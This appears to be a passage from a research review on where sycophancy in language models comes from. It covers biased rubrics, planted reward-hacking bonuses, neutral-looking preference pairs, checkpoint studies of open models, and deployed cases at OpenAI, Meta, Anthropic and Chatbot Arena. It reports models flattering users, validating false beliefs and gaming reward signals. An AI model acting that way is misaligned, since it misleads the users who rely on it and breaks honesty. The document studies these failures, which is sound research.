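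The gap also grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. Longer training might well have produced a bigger effect. But the increase was small, given that the rubrics were chosen because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. In the screening, Claude had predicted that a judge with one of the highest-scoring values would choose the sycophantic response 90% of the time, but the trained models moved only about 2 points from neutral. A judge's stated preference is evidently a poor guide to how much a short training run will change a model.

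Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random. Compared with suppressing those values, emphasising self-expression or awareness of context increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity or clinical precision reduced it. These results make sense given the rubrics. The self-expression rubric rewards making the user feel "understood and validated", and the realistic expectations rubric penalises failing to correct unrealistic assumptions.

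The results for the random values suggest that using an AI labeller doesn't by itself push a model towards flattery, and that the wording of the criteria matters. But these values aren't a sample of what developers use. Real rubrics usually combine several criteria, and some, like Moonshot's, explicitly forbid flattery. To estimate the typical effect of production rubrics, researchers would need to test a sample of them.

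### Which biases a model learns to exploit

A bias in a rubric or judge affects a model only if the model produces the favoured behaviour at least occasionally during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with an AI judge that scored responses against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature, such as praising itself, using certain words or offering blessings. The researchers kept the two scores separate so they could see whether a rising total came from better answers or from the bonus.

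The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of bias and task. The researchers think the favoured feature was too rare in the other two for the model to discover it in time. When the model found the bonus, its real performance fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the unbiased judge raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

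The model tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers. In the instruction-following task, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was clearly less common in successful answers.

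None of the planted biases rewarded agreement with the user, so applying this result to sycophancy is a guess. But agreement should be easy to discover, because users are often right, and when they are, a good answer usually agrees with them.

If a model rarely agrees with false claims, training has fewer sycophantic responses to reward. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B changed slowly even when rewarded directly for sycophancy, because it strongly favoured disagreement at the start. The formula for GRPO helps explain this. If every response in a group corrects the user, they all get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about agreement from that prompt. Newer models that reliably correct false claims may therefore be less affected by a biased rubric, at least on questions where they know the answer.

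### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

In the experiments above, something in the reward favours the unwanted behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model can become more sycophantic even when the preferred responses in its training data are no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

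They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. A user asks a multiple-choice question and then objects to the answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that a textbook contradicts it. The researchers used 11 such objections, none of which proposed a different answer, and 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The flip rate is the share of those answers that a model changes to a wrong one.

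The flip rate of OLMo 3 7B, one of the fully open models, rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO. Nearly half of the 260,000 DPO pairs came from a method called delta learning. Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response in these pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the responses, because the developers assumed that the larger model's would generally be better. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models.

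Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on each part separately. The delta-learning pairs raised its flip rate to 38.1%, and the GPT-judged pairs to 21.1%. They then kept the delta-learning prompts but had other pairs of "teacher" models write the responses. The table shows some of the results.

| Wrote the preferred responses (own flip rate) | Wrote the rejected responses (own flip rate) | Flip rate of the trained model |
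|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

The trained model's flip rate depended much more on the ratio between the teachers' flip rates than on how sycophantic the preferred teacher was. Llama 3.1 8B flipped more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but using Llama as the preferred teacher had a smaller effect because its rejected partner also flipped often. Across all pairs, the logarithm of the ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

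Larger models were usually more sycophantic, so perhaps the student was simply learning to behave like a larger model. The two OLMo 2 teachers help separate these explanations because the smaller one flips more. Preferring the smaller model raised the student's flip rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while preferring the larger one left it at about 12%. That supports the researchers' explanation, though the effect was modest. The ratio doesn't fully explain the results either. Qwen3-14B flips less than Qwen3-4B, so rejecting its responses should have produced the more sycophantic student, but the table shows the opposite.

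Most of the effect seems to come from the contrast between the two responses in each pair. When Blank and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred responses, its flip rate was 21.3%. Six other methods that, like DPO, learn from both preferred and rejected responses produced rates between 32% and 45%.

The researchers found a similar effect in Tülu 3 8B, which started from a different base model. A GPT model had judged the pairs in its original DPO data, and training on them lowered the flip rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. With the same prompts but responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. This is good evidence that the choice of candidate responses can greatly affect sycophancy. The original data is also an example of AI-labelled data that made a model less sycophantic, at least on this test.

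The results depend on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a specific wrong answer. The OLMo model gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. The neutral pairs appear to have made the model give in to vaguer objections that it had previously resisted. The researchers trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested only one kind of sycophancy, so the results don't show whether the same pairs increase praise or agreement on questions of opinion.

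### Why an audit of the labels would miss this

Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the OLMo data without telling it which responses were preferred. It found that 5.93% of preferred responses and 6.41% of rejected ones agreed with the user's views, an agreeability gap of about −0.5 points on a yes/no measure. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. By the standards used to audit hh-rlhf, this dataset favours correction, but training on it more than doubled the model's flip rate.

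One explanation is that the model learns what distinguishes the two teachers. If one teacher writes every preferred response and the other writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(probability that the preferred teacher writes y / probability that the rejected teacher writes y)

This reward applies to any response the teachers could write, including responses to situations that aren't in the data. Qwen3-32B is more than 20 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in after an objection, so under this formula giving in earns a reward of about 3. The student isn't trained on that number directly, but if it learns the general difference between the teachers from 125,000 ordinary pairs, it may also learn how they differ under pressure. In that case the amplification theory would still hold, because the learned reward would favour agreement even though the labelled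 examples don't.

An auditor could identify almost nothing in the data as the cause. Only 4% of the pairs involve multi-turn conversations. A search of these found 11 in which the user made a factual correction, and the preferred response never gave in to a mistaken user. The researchers also tried to find the responsible pairs by comparing the model's internal activity on each pair with the change DPO caused. In earlier work, this method had removed most of a different unwanted behaviour, but here discarding up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce the flip rate. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave a flip rate of 14.3%, and 75,000 were enough to reach 31.1%. The effect therefore seems to be spread thinly across the dataset.

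Developers who use synthetic pairs would need to count how often the preferred response agrees with the user, but also test the models that wrote the responses and, ideally, train a model on the data and measure its sycophancy. Using a varied pool of models, as in the GPT-judged data, may help because the preferred responses then don't all share one model's tendencies.

### Rewards designed to reduce sycophancy

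If a reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty from it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims while otherwise changing the outcome as little as possible. In the simple illustration above, the penalty equals the lead the labels gave agreement, about 0.36 for a 58.8% preference. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement with false claims during training, which is difficult because users often imply their views and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

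*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a more elaborate reward for GRPO. The model answers under low, medium and high social pressure, once with evidence supporting a position and once with evidence against it. The reward has separate terms for resisting pressure, following the evidence and changing position when the evidence changes, and it penalises flattery and hedging. If it penalised only agreement, a model could score well by keeping its position regardless of the evidence.

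OpenAI has used a reward of this general kind to train a released model. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. It doesn't say whether people or AI models assigned the scores. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

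We can't learn from these experiments how common the problem is in production, and GPT-5 shows why. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected rubrics that were likely to cause it, Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately introduced the biases they studied, and Blank and colleagues studied real training data but only for two families of small open models. A commercial developer may combine human labels, rubrics, synthetic pairs and a direct penalty for sycophancy without publishing the weight given to each. Its labels could favour agreement as much as those in hh-rlhf while another part of the reward more than offsets this. The choice of teacher models could also make the assistant more likely to give in, even if the labels look neutral.

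## Sycophancy at each training stage of fully open models

The experiments above changed one part of training at a time. Researchers can also test for sycophancy in copies of a single model that its developer saved after each training stage. If preference pairs are the main cause, agreement with users should jump when preference training begins.

Yang and colleagues tested three models in this way: OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face. Few other models would have been suitable, because most developers of "open" models release only the final version. These two organisations also published the intermediate copies (checkpoints), the training data and the recipe for combining it. Tülu 3 is a partial exception because it builds on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text Meta has not released.

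### Preference pairs made by AI models

The three recipes differ in how they decide which response in a pair counts as better.

| Model | Preference pairs | What decides the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 260,000 | Which model wrote it (125,000 pairs); GPT-4.1's judgement (125,000); the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations |
| Tülu 3 8B | 273,000 | A GPT model's judgement of responses from Tülu 3 itself and from other models |
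| SmolLM3 3B | 169,000 | Tülu 3's existing labels; for the reasoning mode, which model wrote it |

OLMo 3's developers used delta learning, which here meant preferring a large Qwen3 model's responses to a small one's. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains why they also used it for the reasoning version of their model. Training the model to imitate their good responses no longer improved it, so they paired those responses with worse ones. They think the model learns mainly from the difference in quality within a pair, and that the quality of either response matters less.

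Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a model built from public datasets. The model's preference data comes largely from other projects. The pairs for ordinary chat come from Tülu 3. The pairs for the reasoning mode use Tülu 3's prompts and, judging by the dataset's name, the same two Qwen3 models as OLMo 3's pairs. Hugging Face trained the model on both sets with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a relative of DPO.

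None of these descriptions mentions a person comparing two responses. The three models are therefore the closest public stand-in for current practice, in which AI models make many of the judgements, although commercial developers also have expert labels and user ratings. For the same reason, the three models provide limited evidence about human preferences. Yang and colleagues conclude that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. But in the pairs they studied, GPT models and a rule of thumb about model size determined which response was preferred. If preference training had little effect here, that is evidence about AI-made labels, and a developer who trains on user votes like those from Chatbot Arena could see a larger effect.

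### The earlier dispute

Sharma and colleagues attribute sycophancy to labellers directly rewarding agreement. The main alternative explanation is imitation. A language model asked to play an assistant predicts what an assistant would say, and it may have learned from its training text that assistants agree with people. A reward model could also come to favour agreement indirectly, by learning what a typical assistant's reply looks like.

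*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews early measurements, which conflict on whether pretrained models are already sycophantic. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A rerun of one of their tests found little or no such tendency in OpenAI's pretrained models, and clear agreement only in models that OpenAI had later tuned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that Google's larger pretrained models were sycophantic and that instruction tuning made them more so.

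The dispute has become harder to settle with new models because web text collected after 2022 contains many conversations with ChatGPT and similar products. A pretrained model can learn from these conversations how a chatbot behaves after preference training, so sycophancy in a recent pretrained model doesn't rule out preference labels as the original source.

### Scores before and after preference training

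Yang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks. One of them, SycEval, tests whether a model abandons a correct answer. They asked each checkpoint 500 maths and 500 medical questions, then had GPT-5.5 write arguments for a wrong answer. The arguments came in four strengths, from a simple objection to an invented journal citation. They presented each one twice, once after the model's answer and once before the question in a fresh conversation. The score is the share of these attempts that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

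The second benchmark, by Perez and colleagues, tests whether the model agrees with a user's opinions. The user describes their background and views on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% is neutral. The third, *ELEPHANT*, measures emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

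| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
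| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| *ELEPHANT* | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| *ELEPHANT* | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of 0.3 points. In every comparison, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training, so most of the measured sycophancy was already present before that stage.

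The 92% figure slightly understates how much preference training adds to sycophancy, because even a model that ignores the user scores about 50% on the opinion test. If we count only agreement above that level, Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later sycophancy after SFT. Models that agree 80% or 90% of the time also have little room to become more sycophantic.

Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every benchmark during DPO. Half of its preference pairs come from delta learning, the method that raised flip rates in Blank and colleagues' experiments. SmolLM3 was also trained on such pairs, but only for its reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off for their tests. With so few models, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that which responses are paired matters more than whether a model goes through preference training.

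The largest increase during preference training was in Tülu 3, whose agreement on opinions rose by 7.2 points. Most of it came from philosophy, where agreement rose from 77% to 90%. OLMo 3's agreement on opinions rose even more, by 11.7 points, during the later stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. Yang and colleagues offer no explanation for this. Attributing a finished model's sycophancy only to SFT or preference labels can therefore overlook the effect of reinforcement learning.

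### Opposite changes within one score

Some of the scores combine changes that partly cancel out. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO increased the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated the poster's feelings from 74% to 88%, and the share that used indirect language from 66% to 84%. But it reduced the share that accepted the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. The summary score therefore rose by only 4 points.

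The pattern resembles the earlier comparison of preferred and rejected advice, where preferred responses were worded more gently but were no more accepting of the user's framing. AI-made labels may therefore reward the gentle wording found in older public datasets without rewarding agreement on substance.

The count of four in nine also depends on which measures the *ELEPHANT* score includes. Yang and colleagues averaged four of the seven they published. Averaging all seven changes Tülu 3's result during preference training from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.5, which would raise the count to five in nine.

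SycEval results differed between maths and medical questions. After SFT, all three models defended correct answers to maths problems much better than their pretrained versions had. SmolLM3's improvement came before SFT, however. It gave in on 8% of attempts after an intermediate stage of reasoning training and on 37% after SFT. On medical questions, SmolLM3 gave in more often after SFT than its pretrained version had (86% of the time, up from 66%), as did Tülu 3 (80%, up from 61%). The difference between subjects may arise because a model can recheck a calculation when a user objects but has no comparable way to recheck a medical fact.

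### Two behaviours with different origins

In Blank and colleagues' tests, DPO made OLMo 3 give in more often only to objections that named no alternative answer, whereas every objection in SycEval names a wrong answer for the model to adopt. Blank and colleagues' results therefore mostly agree with Yang and colleagues', and Yang and colleagues' benchmarks would have missed the clearest known case of preference training making one of these models more sycophantic.

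Yao and colleagues separated the behaviours more directly. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families, including Tülu 3 and the older OLMo 2, on multiple-choice questions. When the question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pretrained model shifted towards B, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user instead said only that the model's answer seemed wrong, after it had answered, the pretrained models mostly kept their answer. Every later checkpoint gave in to this objection more often than its pretrained version.

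Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 already gave in after SFT. Tülu 3 gave in most at that stage and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more after each successive stage. These changes were in the same directions as those Blank and colleagues found for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3.

Yao and colleagues also show why the share of changed answers can mislead. If p(own) is the probability a model gives its own answer and p(suggested) the probability it gives the user's, its lead is

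lead = ln p(own) − ln p(suggested)

A user's claim reduces this lead by an amount called the push, and the model can adopt the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 2, so it changes its answer. After post-training, it has a lead of 5 and the same claim pushes it by 3, so it keeps its answer even though the user influences it more. Post-training made leads roughly two to twenty times larger in these model families, so a falling score on a test like SycEval may partly reflect a more confident model.

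Sycophancy can also increase before post-training begins, so the pretrained checkpoint is not a neutral starting point. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Each model was given a verdict on a moral question, and the study compared how often it abandoned that verdict after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark. For OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which the developers added instruction data. The model that Yang and colleagues call the pretrained OLMo 3 had already been through mid-training.

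A model's average sycophancy can also stay stable while the questions it gives in on change. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions finished models would give in on, using earlier checkpoints. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for how the model behaved without pressure. Using a different model built on the same pretrained model removed only 19%. For the ordinary chat version of OLMo 3, the checkpoint after SFT removed 53% and the one after DPO removed 92%.

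The last checkpoint before the final model will naturally resemble it most, so these figures overstate the influence of preference training. Still, they suggest that preference data may help determine where a model is sycophantic while barely changing its average sycophancy.

### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. For each of 450 opinion questions, they recorded the activations when the model gave the answer that agreed with the user and when it gave the other answer. They subtracted the second from the first and averaged the results:

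v = average of [activations(agreeing answer) − activations(disagreeing answer)]

The result is a direction in the model's internal space that should correspond to agreeing with the user. The check was to add this direction to the activations while the models answered 20 questions that invited flattery. GPT-4.1 mini rated the sycophancy of the answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratings rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, adding the direction hardly changed the ratings (27 to 28), but subtracting it lowered them to 16.

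The researchers then fed samples of each model's training data through it and measured how far the activations pointed along the direction. For a training example x, the score is

s(x) = (average activations for x − average for all training data) · v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If preference training favours the direction, preferred responses should score higher than rejected ones. They did in all three families:

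| Model | Preferred minus rejected (95% interval) | The same, using the pretrained checkpoint | Human-labelled Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 (0.016 to 0.034) | +0.043 | +0.006 |
| OLMo 3 | +0.020 (0.015 to 0.026) | +0.007 | +0.010 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.021 (0.018 to 0.024) | +0.019 | +0.007 |

The units have no everyday meaning, but the gaps in the second column are between about a sixth and just under half of the distance between average pretraining text and average SFT answers. This suggests that the pairs do lean towards agreement, which seems to conflict with the paper's title. The last column comes from a public collection of Reddit replies ranked by votes, which none of the three models used for preference training. Its gaps are smaller, so they give no sign that people's choices lean further towards agreement than AI-made labels do.

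However, there are good reasons to doubt that the direction measures sycophancy in ordinary training data. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school maths problems, and SmolLM3's consists of summaries. Yang and colleagues also noticed that strong steering made models choose "Agree" even when "Disagree" matched the user's view. The direction may partly represent a cheerful tone or the word "agree".

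Blank and colleagues' audit of OLMo 3's pairs suggests the opposite. Responses that endorsed a false premise usually lost, and when only one response endorsed a true premise, it won 87% of the time. Labels like these reward agreeing with users who are right, which is what a developer would want. The audit is the better evidence about the labels because it is based on what the responses tell the user.

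### Volume and influence

Yang and colleagues' case against SFT data is based partly on its volume. SFT and preference data had similar average scores along the direction, but the models were trained on many more SFT examples than preference pairs: 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for OLMo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were also SFT datasets.

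The scores at each checkpoint are much stronger evidence for the role of SFT than the number of training examples, which is a poor measure of influence. In SFT, a model learns to imitate one response, while a preference pair also trains it away from another, which emphasizes whatever distinguishes the two. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, training on 75,000 neutral-looking pairs more than doubled OLMo 3's flip rate, even though the model had already been trained on millions of SFT examples.

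All three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work with models of up to 72 billion parameters and again found that claims in the prompt influenced both pretrained and finished models. But nobody outside the companies can test a leading commercial model at each stage of its training.

### Preferences that arrive through SFT

The most serious objection is that commercial models generated a sizeable part of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and those models had been through preference training themselves. Suppose raters in 2022 and 2023 favoured agreeable answers, a company trained a model on their choices, and another developer used that model to write SFT examples. The new model would learn agreeableness by imitation, and comparing its checkpoints would make SFT look like the source. Both sides of the earlier dispute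 would then be partly right.

Imitation can raise sycophancy. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic when Blank and colleagues trained it only to copy the preferred responses in its DPO data. But it then flipped more often than Qwen3-32B, which had written many of those responses, so copying can't fully explain the increase.

Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence, because the companies that made the source models don't publish their data. In their comparison, Reddit replies scored below both SFT and preference data, but this doesn't settle the question either, because people wrote the replies in a different style from an assistant's, and style affects the score.

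Replacing crowdworkers with experts or AI labellers may therefore not remove the crowdworkers' influence if a developer uses another company's model to write SFT examples. The crowdworkers' preferences could persist in the example answers, and an audit of the new preference pairs would not detect them there.

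## Evidence from deployed products and their users

The open models in the previous section learned mostly from AI-made labels. Companies can also train commercial assistants on users' reactions to answers, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. No public dataset reproduces this kind of preference data. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each described what some of their users' reactions reward.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

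On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

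OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past chats, and used fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

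If this is right, OpenAI had two production signals that pushed in opposite directions. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction higher than an agreeing answer by an amount c, and the ratings signal scores the agreeing answer higher by an amount a. With weights w₁ on the primary signal and w₂ on the ratings, the net reward for agreeing is

w₂ × a − w₁ × c

This becomes positive once w₂/w₁ exceeds c/a. If a is twice c, training starts to favour agreement when the ratings have more than half the weight of the primary signal. A company can therefore make its model sycophantic without changing any existing labels. OpenAI hasn't said what its primary signal consists of, so we can't tell whether expert labels, AI judgements or something else had been limiting the model's sycophancy.

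OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it described them as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI thinks its users' ratings can favour agreement, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy.

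How OpenAI tested the model before launch is at least as informative as how it trained the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings, so a favourable result was almost guaranteed and was little evidence that the answers were sound.

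Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who knew the company's written guidelines well, thought the model felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users had reacted well, and later called that the wrong decision. This is only an anecdote about a few people, but here the experts applying written standards were less easily pleased than users.

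User feedback was also one of the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided, within two days, that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Users evidently reward flattery only up to a point. A person may approve of one pleasing answer but be tired of them by the tenth, and the people who complain about a model may not be the ones who press thumbs-up. Ratings of single answers capture the initial approval much better than the later weariness.

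### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate. In a cleaner experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' reactions.

People using the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, but they do this for only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were the best predictor of whether people kept using the product. When the share of responses with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may give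 more hearts.

The researchers built a dataset of one million responses, 10% of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a response would receive one. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each version gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, based on annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

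| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (+0.7% to +18.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (+19% to +37%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are relative to a very low starting rate, so a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

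The rise in goodbyes shows how such a signal can mislead. People often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting, and the most strongly optimised version sometimes said it at every turn. A phrase associated with twice as many hearts became almost four times as common, the kind of amplification Shapira and colleagues describe. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

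This error is less likely with preference pairs because both responses answer the same message, so the user's mood and the stage of the conversation can't explain why one of them won. A heart belongs to a single response, and a reward model trained on hearts may score that response highly because of goodwill that came from the situation. For example, an assistant probably agrees more often when the user is right and the conversation is going well, and people may give more hearts in those conversations whatever the assistant says. A reward model could then favour agreement even if no user had ever preferred a false answer to a true one.

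The experiment is much better evidence about warmth than about false agreement, because Han and colleagues tracked tone, goodbyes, helpfulness and safety but not how often each version endorsed users' mistakes. Two findings suggest that a reward based on hearts would do little to prevent false agreement. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, although people did give hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely reduced these penalties, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct them.

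Han and colleagues also tested whether their reward model could predict users' reactions to ten other versions of the chatbot. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. They suggest using such scores to decide which models to release, but only together with checks on factuality and other qualities, because the scores alone would mainly favour a positive tone. The correlation shows that the reward model measures what users like, but, as with OpenAI's A/B test, it can't show whether they are right to like it.

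### Thumbs-up ratings at Anthropic

The closest disclosure from 2026 is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of hh-rlhf, and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

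In some of the conversations studied, Claude was plainly sycophantic, validating elaborate stories of persecution and grandiose spiritual claims with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". Severe cases of potentially distorted beliefs occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but all forms of the problem were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

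The researchers also examined conversations with user feedback. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average conversation, for each of the three kinds. So in late 2024 and 2025, Claude's users still tended to approve of some conversations that could harm them.

This is limited evidence about agreement for two reasons. The category includes conversations in which Claude wrote romantic messages word for word at the user's request, and people may reasonably approve of getting what they requested. The comparison is also with all rated conversations, so if people generally give thumbs-up more readily when discussing their relationships than when debugging code, that alone would put these conversations above average. A high approval rate also doesn't show that Anthropic trains on these ratings, although Sharma, McCain and colleagues say that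 human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants generally.

They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the response with greater disempowerment potential higher. The Claude 2 reward model gave a similar result in 2023, sometimes scoring flattery above truth. In both cases, making honesty a stated goal of the labelling does not seem to have been enough to prevent such scores.

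### A model tuned for voters

Votes from Chatbot Arena are public, but they influence private decisions because companies want their models to rank highly there. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. The entered version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons involving that version and tightened their rules.

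Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two versions' responses. Here their strength measure is the share of response pairs in which the Arena version showed more of a trait, minus the share in which the public version did.

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
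| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

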